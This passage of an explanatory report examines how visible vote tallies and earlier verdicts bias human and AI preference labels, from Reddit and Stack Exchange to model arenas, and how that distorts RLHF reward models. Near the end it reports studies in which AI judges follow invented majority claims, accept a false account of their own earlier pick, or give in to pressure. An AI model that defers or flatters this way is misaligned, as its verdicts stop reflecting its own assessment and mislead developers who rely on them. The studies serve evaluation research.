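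According to MIT News, an artificial upvote from the researchers made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. These are relative increases, so if 5% of viewers would have upvoted a comment anyway, the artificial upvote would raise that to 6.6%. Comments with an artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough extra upvotes to cancel them out.

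The site listed comments by recency, so an extra vote didn't move a comment up the page. That removes the largest exposure effect, but an unusual score might still make people stop and read. In a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) reports that both kinds of artificial vote drew attention to comments and led more people to vote. But the team followed the same users over time and found little evidence that the artificial votes brought in a different type of voter. Instead, the fraction of upvotes changed within groups of similar users. Taylor concludes that changes of opinion were at least one significant part of the effect.

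This is some of the best evidence for a judgment effect outside the laboratory, although it doesn't show how much of the 32% was due to changed opinions. If all of it was, and the same increase applied to one of two equally good answers, that answer would get 1.32 votes for every vote the other got, or 57% of the total. That is close to the 59% who chose the top answer in the laboratory when it had a "most popular" label. But 57% is probably too high for paid raters, since part of the 32% came from people who wouldn't otherwise have voted, and paid raters have to pick an answer either way.

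In this experiment, an early upvote raised the final score but an early downvote didn't lower it, so random early votes would inflate scores on average. This also conflicts with linear averaging, under which Knyazev and Oosterhuis proved that herding leaves the average score unchanged. Preference labels can't inflate in quite the way scores do, because a vote for one answer is also a vote against the other.

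Early upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, information technology, general news or "fun". This doesn't neatly match the laboratory results, where tallies mattered most on questions that required expertise, because economics and technology seem to require more expertise than culture.

### The same experiment on Reddit

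SHP's labels come from Reddit, where votes also affect how many people see a comment. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran two experiments there between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and, after a delay of up to an hour, randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Another program did the same with comments on a post that was rising in popularity. The researchers recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own vote.

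| Artificial vote | Effect on average score of posts | Effect on average score of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | 11.0% higher | No significant change |
| Downvote | 5.2% lower | 37.4% lower |

An upvote also made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, roughly the score a post needs to become a hit. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) first reported the results on posts. It describes the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication.

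Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for posts to visibility. A post with more votes appears higher on the page, more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. If so, this is an exposure effect, which wouldn't occur when a rater has to compare two answers. But the researchers didn't measure views, so some of the gain may have come from people liking a post more because of its score.

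Visibility could also explain why downvotes did lasting damage on Reddit but not in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. Readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment, which they will where the newest comments come first. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, and Glenski and Weninger suspect that a single downvote could push a comment in a busy thread out of sight. If so, the losing comment in an SHP pair may have been as good as the winner but happened to get a downvote first.

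The 37% figure needs caution, however. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of an upvote, a downvote or neither, but the three groups contain 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large imbalance, and the groups in the post experiment are almost equal. If comments dropped out of the data for reasons related to their treatment, the groups would no longer be comparable. Most comments also received no votes, so the averages depend heavily on a few popular ones. The researchers didn't record where on the page each comment appeared.

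### Separating the list from the count

Stack Exchange also sorts answers by score and shows the score beside each one. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) tried to work out which features of an answer led people to vote for it. They used about 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities between 2009 and 2014. For each vote, they reconstructed the answers the voter could have chosen. They then fitted a statistical model with a dozen features, including the answer's position, current score and age, and its writer's reputation.

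An answer's position on the page and its share of the page's words mattered most. Voters were more likely to choose answers near the top or with a large share of the words. Both features predicted votes better as the number of answers grew from 2 to 20. Once the model included share, an answer's word count had a slightly negative effect, so people may have chosen long answers because they noticed them filling the screen, not because they preferred more detail.

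Burghardt and colleagues conclude that following other voters was not a very significant influence on Stack Exchange. If so, earlier votes mattered by moving answers up the page, and the score shown beside an answer added little. But the site sorts answers by score, so position and score nearly always change together, and a statistical model can't reliably separate their effects. Position also partly reflects quality, because good answers tend to rise to the top.

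Acceptance provides a partial check because it can change while the answer's text stays the same. Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker accepted it than before, and the difference grew with the number of answers. This looks like voters following the asker's choice, but the green check mark on an accepted answer may also simply catch the eye. Later voters could also be a different group that relies more on such shortcuts.

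In Anthropic's Stack Exchange scores, an accepted answer gets an extra point, which raises its score about as much as doubling its upvotes would. If acceptance also attracts upvotes, the formula counts the asker's choice twice, once as a bonus and again through the voters who followed it. Burghardt and colleagues found that askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did, so the asker's choice may also reflect what was easiest to see.

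Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, varied list order and vote counts independently to separate their effects. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a list of 100 science stories, each with a title and a summary, and asked them to recommend the ones that reported important science. Some workers saw the stories in a fixed order, others saw the story with the most recent vote at the top, and a control group saw them in random order with no vote counts. Hogg and Lerman ran the first two versions both with and without counts, a comparison that MusicLab lacked because none of its groups saw a sorted list without its counts.

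Hogg and Lerman estimate that vote counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. After accounting for position and content, stories with the highest vote counts did about twice as well as stories with the lowest. But the highest group includes only 165 cases of a story appearing on someone's screen, compared with about 76,000 in the lowest group.

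The counts also affected which stories people examined. Participants who opened full articles before voting were relatively more likely to choose stories with high counts. But with counts visible they opened fewer articles in total, an average of 2.5 instead of 4.3, and participants as a whole spent about 20% less time on the task. Labelling projects that show counts may therefore be wrong to assume that raters read both answers, especially if the pay is as low as the 12 cents participants earned here.

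Hogg and Lerman's strongest evidence for a judgment effect comes from people who opened the full article. They recommended 50% of the stories they opened when counts were hidden and 66% when counts were visible. The increase appeared when the researchers compared the same stories with and without counts, so it wasn't just because counts led people to better stories. When counts were visible, people also recommended 75% of the stories with high counts, compared with 65% of those with low counts.

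These comparisons are of the same stories, but the readers who opened them may differ. People who could see counts opened fewer articles, so they may have opened only those that already interested them most. Such readers would recommend a larger share of what they opened even if the counts didn't affect their opinions. This difference in readers could explain some of the 16-point increase, although it less easily explains why the high-count stories did better, since popularity should also attract readers who are less interested in the story itself. The MusicLab data have the same problem, because a high count could change who listened to a song.

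If the effect is real, it is much larger than the average effect on verdicts in MusicLab. Hogg and Lerman suggest this is because MusicLab visitors chose songs for themselves, whereas these workers were recommending stories to other people, which makes what others liked more relevant. A rater who follows a company's guidelines is also judging on someone else's behalf, so in this respect preference labelling looks more like recommending science stories than downloading music.

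The counts made votes more unequal in both list orders, but their effect on unpredictability was less clear. When the most recent votes determined the order, the correlation between two parallel worlds was 0.78 without counts and 0.63 with them. In the fixed order, it was 0.87 without counts and 0.90 with them. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only two worlds for each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in unpredictability.

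Exposure is therefore probably the larger problem for datasets built from public votes, and the timestamp rule solves only part of it. A dataset builder could correct more of it with a record of how many people saw each comment, or with votes from pages that listed answers in random order. Neither would remove the smaller effect of the visible score on people who had read both comments.

### What voters see in a model arena

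Model arenas avoid most of this by hiding earlier votes. Arena also reveals the models' names only after the vote, and its ranking excludes votes cast while the names were visible.

The French government runs a similar site, which *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes. The site opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with 104 models available. Visitors see two unlabelled answers side by side and can continue the conversation before voting. They can also react to individual messages. After they give feedback, the site names and describes the models and estimates the energy each answer used.

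Hiding the models' names also hides each model's record in earlier votes, which on compar:IA would cover about 4,800 votes on average. But both sites publish leaderboards, which could sway a voter who guesses which model wrote which answer.

Some models have a recognisable style, and regular visitors can learn it because both sites reveal the models' names after each vote. A visitor can also ask a model who made it, which is one reason Arena's rule about visible names matters.

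Even occasional recognition could change a ranking noticeably. Suppose the leading model wins 55% of blind comparisons against a rival. If 10% of voters recognised it and always chose it, it would win 59.5%, and its lead on the Elo scale that arenas commonly use would grow from about 35 points to 67. There is no evidence that recognition is this common or that people who recognise a leader always vote for it, and some might vote against it.

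A voter who recognises no model could still learn from a leaderboard which style tends to win, and hiding the models' names wouldn't stop that from affecting their judgment. Termignon and colleagues already expect voters to favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, and note that some voters may not read both answers carefully.

Researchers could look for leaderboard effects in compar:IA's open data, because the site collected votes for about a year before it published its first ranking in November 2025. If the ranking swayed people, models near the top should have won more often afterward against the same opponents, even on similar prompts. Changes to the models or the audience could also produce this pattern. An experiment that showed the leaderboard to randomly chosen visitors before they voted would be more convincing.

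Schools may be a larger source of dependent votes on compar:IA. The site has been popular in classrooms, and participants in its workshops, *Les Duels de l'IA*, discuss the models' answers as a group. A national digital-skills platform expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026. Students who talk before voting can influence each other as much as a tally on the screen would. The site doesn't require accounts and keeps only short-term session identifiers, so analysts would struggle to tell which votes came from the same classroom.

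### Why more comparisons don't raise an arena score

Arenas don't compare all models equally often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that Chatbot Arena (Arena's original name) included models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta in substantially more comparisons than other developers' models. The researchers asked the organisers about this in November 2024. In December, the organisers published a policy promising a consistent sampling rate, but the researchers continued to see differences. Some of the researchers work at Cohere Labs (Willison, 2025), and Cohere's models compete on the site.

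On Reddit, a comment that more people see can collect more upvotes, and its score rises. An arena score works differently because it depends on how often a model wins, not on how many wins it has. Arenas usually calculate scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model a strength R. The chance that model A beats model B is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The calculation finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded wins and losses. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons against a group of equally matched rivals comes out about 70 points above them, whether it won 600 out of 1,000 or 6,000 out of 10,000. The extra comparisons only make the estimate more precise, reducing its standard error from about 11 points to 3.5. Choosing weak opponents wouldn't raise a model's score much either, because the formula accounts for their strength.

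More comparisons can still help a developer indirectly, because each one provides another real prompt and a human verdict on its model's answer. Singh and colleagues estimate that training on Arena data can significantly improve a model's ranking. A company whose models appear more often can therefore learn more about what Arena's voters like, and its next model may win more often. The higher win rate would then reflect those voters' actual preferences, and wouldn't require any voter to know what others chose.

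Developers can also benefit from testing many versions in private and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that reached second place. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 11 points, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average, through luck alone. Ten times as many comparisons per variant would reduce this bias to about 7 points. The bias would disappear if the published score used only votes collected after the developer chose which variant to release.

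LMArena disputes the charge of favouritism. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it thanks the researchers and promises improvements, but maintains that any developer may submit as many private variants as the site has capacity for, and that large companies test more models because they build more. It also counts nine pre-release models from Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as from xAI or OpenAI. But under equal access, any developer with enough models to test could still gain a statistical advantage by choosing the best of many scores.

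Singh and colleagues also criticise how the site retires models, and found that it removed fewer proprietary models than open ones. The Bradley–Terry calculation can rank two models that never met if they share opponents, but removing models leaves fewer shared opponents. The calculation also assumes that a model's strength relative to its rivals stays the same, while a retired model's record reflects the prompts people were writing before it was removed.

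Unequal sampling makes arena data more concentrated when measured by wins instead of win rates. Suppose two models each win half their comparisons, but one appears in 10,000 and the other in 2,000. They have 5,000 and 1,000 wins, so the Gini coefficient for their wins is 0.33, although voters liked them equally and never saw each other's choices. The coefficient for their win rates is zero. If a developer trains a reward model on the raw votes, the training data will still contain five times as many winning answers from the first model as from the second.

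## Annotators and AI judges who are shown an earlier verdict

The cleanest test for preference labels would be to have people compare two model outputs and show only a random half of them other raters' choices. A limited search found no such experiment, and none on reviewers who see a first human rater's preference or on raters who see an AI's rating of the two outputs. The available evidence is therefore indirect, although one study comes fairly close.

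### Raters told that 85% of people prefer one answer

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) mainly tested AI judges, models that compare other models' outputs, but it also gave similar comparisons to 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker read a question, a reference answer and two chatbots' answers. Below these, a note gave an invented statistic, either that "85% of people believe that System A is better" or the same for System B. Each worker judged 15 pairs twice, once with the note favouring each answer.

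Workers followed the note on 47% of pairs. Koo and colleagues give 25% as the rate for random clicking, which implies that a pair counted only if the worker followed both notes. A worker with a firm preference who ignored the notes would score zero, because one of the two notes would always contradict that preference.

Much of this effect may be unrelated to popularity. In a parallel test with 75 workers, the note contained an irrelevant sentence about one of the systems, such as a claim that it likes to eat apples and oranges. Workers chose the system mentioned in the note both times on 35% of pairs.

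We can roughly convert these figures to single choices, where 50% would mean no effect. Workers picked the answer with the popularity note about 69% of the time if their two choices were independent, and about 74% if nobody went against both notes. For the irrelevant sentence, the same assumptions give 59% and 68%. The claim about the majority added perhaps 6 to 9 points to the effect of mentioning a system at all, which is similar to the effect of the "most popular" label that Burghardt and colleagues tested.

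These numbers are uncertain because the study had no group that judged the pairs without a note, and because a 12-point gap between two groups of 75 could easily be due to chance if each worker either always followed the notes or never did. Workers also had reasons to distrust the notes that ordinary raters wouldn't have, since they saw contradictory figures for the same pair and had a reference answer to check against. But some may have taken a note just above the question as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

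### Annotators who start from a suggested label

Larger experiments have tested how seeing a model's suggested label affects annotators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 annotators to tag excerpts from recorded community conversations by theme. Their main set had 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and COVID vaccines, with 20 possible tags. Five people tagged each excerpt. One group worked unaided, while three others saw tags suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted on the screen.

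The table shows what fraction of GPT-4's suggested tags the annotators also applied:

| Annotators who applied the tag | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators agreed unanimously most often when the tags were already highlighted. Naming AI as the source made little difference to how helpful annotators found the suggestions.

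A majority vote exaggerates how far each person moved. Suppose all tags were alike and the suggestion raised each annotator's chance of applying a tag from 45% to 70%. The chance that at least three of five annotators apply it would then double, from 41% to 84%. The real tags differed, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a moderate influence on individuals can greatly change a dataset that keeps only the majority label.

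The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the labels. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the three personal motives for getting vaccinated when people worked alone, with 4 excerpts. When people saw suggestions as plain text, it had 19 excerpts and tied for second.

These results don't show whether the labels became more accurate, because the task had no answer key. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human majority using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed tags and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unaided annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions. The model's tags were the same both times, so the whole increase came from annotators choosing tags closer to the model's. When Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied the suggestions, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

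Annotators may have moved toward the suggestions for good reasons, since it is easy to overlook a fitting tag among 20. They don't seem to have clicked through without reading. Those who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others and took longer per excerpt (66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, against 54 without), though some of that time went to an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with unaided people, so the two models may share an interpretation of the tags that most people don't.

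The shift would probably be smaller for preference labels, because a rater comparing two answers already sees both, whereas a suggested tag can point an annotator to a theme they would never have considered.

### Suggestions with a known right answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) could measure accuracy in *Bias in the Loop* because their task had an answer key. They asked 2,784 participants to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. A typical screen read "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" and asked whether this was correct, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each participant checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong suggestion.

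People caught more of the errors that were easier to check. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were printed on every screen.

Adding reviewers makes a majority more likely to catch easy errors but less likely to catch hard ones. If five people each have an 82% chance of catching a mistake, a majority will catch it 96% of the time. If each has a 31% chance, a majority will catch it only 18% of the time, so the developer would usually see most reviewers approve a wrong label.

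The difficulty of the task, and not only deference to the AI, explains part of the low scores. For one table, the AI's suggestion was correct, but recognising this required understanding a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions. Only 21% of participants accepted the suggestion, although deferring to the AI would have given them the right answer. Every participant saw a suggestion, so it is unknown how many would have made the same errors without one.

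Some people were easier to influence than others. Participants who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. On a matter of taste, this can distort the result if people who are easier to influence also have different preferences, as Kontalexi and colleagues showed. If AI enthusiasts tend to like long, confident answers and also tend to accept suggestions, a suggested label would mostly erase their preferences.

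Participants also rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, when they had to type in a correction for each one they rejected. Overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement, 66% without). A labelling screen that required a reason only from raters who overruled an earlier choice would probably discourage overruling in the same way. NVIDIA's raters have to justify every pick, so they save no effort by agreeing.

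A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy. Starting with three wrong suggestions in a row didn't make people noticeably warier either, which is worrying for anyone who hopes raters will learn to ignore a bad tally.

Beck and colleagues based their predictions partly on survey research, where "dependent verification" means checking a code with the first coder's decision in view. The theory is that reviewers try to save effort, rely on shortcuts, trust sources they like, and assume the first coder had a reason for the choice. A reviewer who checks a colleague's preference label is in a similar position. But Beck and colleagues tested these ideas only with suggestions presented as coming from an AI, and people might trust a colleague more or less than an AI.

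Agreement is a poor measure of quality when annotators start from the same label, whoever made it. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work in which annotators' errors were more systematic when they started from pre-filled labels and more random when they didn't. A majority vote can cancel random errors, but not errors that everybody shares.

### When discussion makes labels more accurate

Contact between annotators can also correct shared errors. In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) had Mechanical Turk workers answer a question alone, then see a partner's answer and chat for two minutes, then submit a final answer. The workers told huskies from malamutes in photographs, read licence plates, or transcribed short audio clips, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Ho and Yin compared them with workers who answered alone.

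Discussion reduced errors in all three tasks. The dog experiment, which had 388 workers, is the most relevant to preference labels because it also involved a choice between two options. When people worked alone, the majority label was wrong for about 20% of the photographs, however many labels the researchers added, because most people misidentified the same dogs. After discussion, it was wrong for about 10%.

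These gains are measured against the truth, so they don't just reflect agreement between workers. They probably came from the conversations. Workers who knew they would have a partner did spend more time on each photograph before the discussion (21 seconds instead of 16), but their first answers were significantly better only in the audio task. In the chats, workers pointed out features that their partner had missed. One pair worked out a licence plate letter by letter after one of them zoomed in.

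A vote count doesn't include such reasons, which may help explain why counts made majorities less accurate in Frey and van de Rijt's experiments. Ho and Yin's workers also committed to an answer before they saw anyone else's, so they had both opinions to discuss when they talked. Ho and Yin cite other researchers who got more accurate labels by showing workers a different answer and the arguments for it.

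Discussion should therefore help raters decide which of two answers has the right drug dose. Its effect is less clear when they disagree about which of two poems is better. They may well come to agree, but nobody can check whether the agreed label is an improvement or just reflects who argued more confidently.

The workers did no better when they later did the same kind of task alone. This is disappointing for training but mildly reassuring about dependence between labels. If what people learn from a partner applies only to the item they discussed, a conversation about one pair of outputs may not affect many other labels. General advice, such as a chat message that shorter answers are better, could still affect many of them.

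### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Raters may follow others more readily if their own preferences are weak. Two recent papers suggest that many of these preferences are weak, although neither study showed raters anyone else's choice.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had picked an answer that linked the name "Lucifer" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

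Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier studies found it with photographs of faces. The effect suggests that raters can give plausible reasons for a label they never chose. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that a rater judged a pair independently, especially if the rater started from a pre-filled label.

The study shows less about how strongly raters held their preferences. Participants couldn't see the two responses together on the explanation page, so they may have forgotten the wording even if they had been sure which was better. Some participants who hadn't reported a swap gave explanations that matched their original choice. Others may have noticed the swap but not wanted to complain, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of it. Raters recorded their choices before the swap, so the experiment didn't measure whether anyone would have changed their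 choice. Wu cites other experiments in which a swap influenced people's later choices of faces and their voting intentions.

In the other paper, Ghafouri and colleagues examine whether raters agree with themselves. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Each annotator saw some prompts that differed only in wording, and about 17% of these paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two nearly equivalent requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0.

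Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, which flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts flipped because the less consistent annotators were also more lenient. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest.

This shows that the majority verdict depends heavily on who is in the sample, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't be very inconsistent, so the filter may favour severe raters as well as careful ones. The ratings are also of single prompts, and people may be more consistent when they compare two outputs.

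A tally sways raters with weak preferences more if it multiplies the odds of a choice by a fixed factor. Suppose seeing a majority for A doubles the odds that a rater picks A. A rater who would have picked A 50% of the time now picks it 67% of the time, a rise of 17 points. For a rater who would have picked A 90% of the time, the rise is only 5 points. Under linear averaging, weak preferences increase the tally's influence only if raters with weaker preferences give the tally more weight. That seems likely, but neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues tested it.

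Unstable preferences also make the tally less informative. If the first three raters have no real view and choose between two responses at random, they will all pick the same one a quarter of the time, and the fourth rater will see a 3–0 lead that looks like evidence.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that human feedback reflects both people's underlying preferences and the interface that collects them. A visible count would be one part of that interface, but other parts can also affect feedback, so an experiment on counts should show both groups otherwise identical screens.

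### AI judges told what most people prefer

Researchers can vary the majority claim shown to an AI judge by changing one line of the prompt. Koo and colleagues gave 16 models the same "85% of people" note that they showed to human workers. ChatGPT followed the note in 86% of comparisons, the open model Vicuna in 81%, and GPT-4 in 0%. Random choice would score 25% on this measure.

The percentage in the note made little difference to some models. When Koo and colleagues changed it from 85% to 0%, ChatGPT stopped following the note altogether, but Vicuna still followed it in 79% of comparisons, apparently reacting more to the mention of a system's name than to the number. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

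*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) also finds large effects. The researchers tested three specialised models that developers can use as cheap judges: TypeSafe's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. These return a choice and a probability without an explanation. The models compared jokes, chatbot responses and summaries, with 1,500 pairs for each task. The prompt included a claim that 80% of previous readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, followed by an instruction to judge only the texts. In a second run, the researchers swapped the percentages.

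The table shows how often the swap changed the model's pick. The figures in brackets show how often the pick changed when the researchers repeated the same request.

| Task | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 22.0% (3.2%) | 10.1% (3.0%) | 40.4% (0.1%) |
| Chatbot responses | 18.3% (2.6%) | 9.7% (3.2%) | 27.1% (0%) |
| Summaries | 16.2% (1.7%) | 12.5% (2.7%) | 34.2% (0%) |

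Perplexity Decider was the most repeatable model and also the easiest to sway. A developer who ran the same request several times would have found almost no variation, and might have trusted the model for that reason.

Human annotators had disagreed on half the pairs in each dataset, so the models would probably change their picks less often on clearer pairs. The changes also reduced agreement with human preferences less than the table might suggest. A false majority supports the better text about half the time, so it corrects some mistakes while causing others. The largest reported drops were for Perplexity Decider on jokes. It matched human preferences about 77% of the time in the original test, and a claim that favoured the first or second joke reduced agreement by about 5 or 6 points compared with a neutral note.

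The models can be compared only roughly with people, because a model's stated probability is not the same as how often a crowd would choose a text. If a model takes a linear average of its own view and the claimed share of readers, raising that share from 20% to 80% should move its probability by 60 points times the weight it gives the claim. The probability moved by 4 to 7 points for Clef Flash, which implies a weight of roughly 0.1, by about 13 points for Jev (roughly 0.2), and by 19 to 28 points for Perplexity Decider (roughly 0.3 to 0.5). In van de Rijt's experiment with false vote counts, people gave the tally a weight of about 0.2 to 0.3.

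The source of the reported opinion can also matter. When choosing between two texts, all three models responded less to a claim that an earlier automated judge had picked one than to the claim about readers. The claim about the judge had an effect of only 0.3 points on Jev's choices between summaries. These results fit *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), which found that the claimed source of a group's opinion could outweigh the information in it, and that models deferred more to human experts than to other models. But when Perplexity Decider scored each summary instead of choosing between two, the earlier judge's rating moved its scores by 10 points out of 100, compared with 7 for readers' ratings.

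Findings for these specialised models may not apply to general chatbots that can reason before they answer. Wu tested fifteen general models without any claim about a majority. After a model had chosen between two responses, the next message referred to the other one as its choice, in a neutral tone. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the error in 4 to 33% of cases. They were more likely to accept it when their original preference had been weak.

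Explicit pressure to change was far more effective, even though the message correctly stated what the model had picked. The median model gave in 91% of the time. This resembles normative influence in people, since the model goes along with a demand without learning anything about the responses. A visible tally is probably closer to the calm message than to a demand, but a prompt that tells a judge to "take the majority view seriously" could make the tally more like a demand.

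### Why one stated percentage is not a feedback process

In all these tests of a stated majority, the researchers chose the percentage, and the judge's answer didn't change it. In a feedback process, each verdict is added to the tally that the next judge sees. To predict where that would lead, we would need to know how judges respond across the full range of percentages, and a single swap between 80% and 20% tests only two of them.

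Even those two points can mislead when averaged over many pairs. Perplexity Decider changed its pick on 40% of the pairs of jokes. If every change followed the readers, it picked the joke with 80% support about 70% of the time overall. That average might suggest that a false lead of that size would shrink, since 70% is less than 80%.

But the average combines two different groups of pairs. On 60% of them, the model picked the same joke whichever one readers had supposedly preferred, so a false lead would disappear if the judges kept voting. On the other 40%, it picked whichever joke 80% of readers had supposedly preferred. If every later judge did the same, an 80% lead would grow even if it belonged to the worse joke. Lock-in could therefore be common on close pairs, even though the average response suggests that leads correct themselves.

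Whether an early lead would reach 80% depends on how judges respond to smaller leads and whether they consider the number of votes. The prompts gave percentages but not the number of readers. A real tally begins at 1–0, a 100% majority from one vote. A sensible judge would mostly ignore that majority, but one that looked only at the percentage might follow it.

Influence between votes can build up only if the judges would sometimes disagree, for instance because they are different models. Perplexity Decider almost never changed its answer to a repeated request, so calling it 100 times would produce about 100 identical votes with or without a tally.

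Suppose that, of three judges, one prefers A and two prefer B. If they vote independently, the result is always 2–1 for B, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.17. If they vote in turn and each follows whichever answer is ahead, the other two copy the first judge and the vote is unanimous. When the order is random, A wins all three votes a third of the time and B wins them the rest of the time. A's average share is still one third, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.5, and A's share differs between two worlds by an average of 44 percentage points.

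Researchers could run this experiment cheaply with a few dozen different models. They would repeat it several times, shuffling the order in which the models judge each pair and starting a new tally each time, then compare the results with the models' independent votes. This would measure concentration and unpredictability for AI panels. It would be a poor substitute for testing people, because the same note about an 85% majority that swayed human workers in the study by Koo and colleagues had no effect on GPT-4 and an overwhelming effect on ChatGPT.

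## What dependent labels do to a reward model and how collection can prevent it

Training can magnify a small shift in the votes, so a tally matters even if it changes only a few raters' minds. When a modest majority of raters prefers one kind of answer, the trained chatbot can end up giving that kind almost every time.

### From a vote share to a trained model

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which arenas also use on a different scale. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

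e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If a share p of raters prefers A, the difference that fits their votes is the logarithm of the odds:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of raters prefer A when they judge alone, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the reward difference, which is the natural log of the odds, is 0.41. If seeing earlier choices raises A's share to about 69%, where the multiplicative response curve settles when λ is 0.5, the odds rise to 2.25 to 1 and the difference doubles to 0.81. This nine-point shift is only an illustration, but a "most popular" label moved choices by seven points in the experiment by Burghardt and colleagues.

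Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The size of the penalty is β. According to Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, perfect training would give each answer y a probability proportional to

π_start(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π_start(y) is its probability under the starting model. If A and B start out equally likely, this formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.25, odds of 1.5 become 1.5⁴, or about 5, and the chatbot gives answer A 84% of the time. Odds of 2.25 become about 26, and it gives A 96% of the time. So an answer that 40% of raters preferred appears 16% of the time after training on independent labels, but only 4% of the time after training on the influenced ones.

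| β | A's probability, independent labels (60%) | A's probability, influenced labels (69%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.9% |

In this example, showing the tally has the same effect as halving β. A developer could offset this by doubling β, but that would also weaken training on pairs where the tally had no effect.

Equal starting probabilities are a special case. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the starting model often strongly favoured one of them, possibly because the responses differed in length. Suppose the starting model gives A 10% and B 90%. With β = 0.25, training on independent labels raises A to 36%, but training on influenced labels raises it to 74%, so showing raters the tally changes the chatbot's usual answer from B to A.

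These calculations assume that the reward model fits the vote shares exactly and that training reaches its optimum, but developers often stop training early. A reward model also learns from thousands of pairs, so if early votes happen to favour a short answer on one pair and a long answer on another, much of the distortion cancels out. The 69% case arises only if votes shift in a consistent direction across pairs, for example because tallies exaggerate whatever most raters already like, or because raters have heard that long answers tend to win. Under linear averaging, the expected share stays at 60%, and the main harm is that the labels look more reliable than they are.

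### Why copied agreement misleads

Suppose again that 60% of raters independently prefer A, and that five raters judge each of many similar pairs. If they judge alone, they will all agree on about 9% of pairs, and 88% of those will favour the more popular answer. If the last four always copy the first, they will all agree on every pair, but only 60% will favour the more popular answer. A developer who treats unanimity as a sign of quality would keep all the copied labels and trust them far too much.

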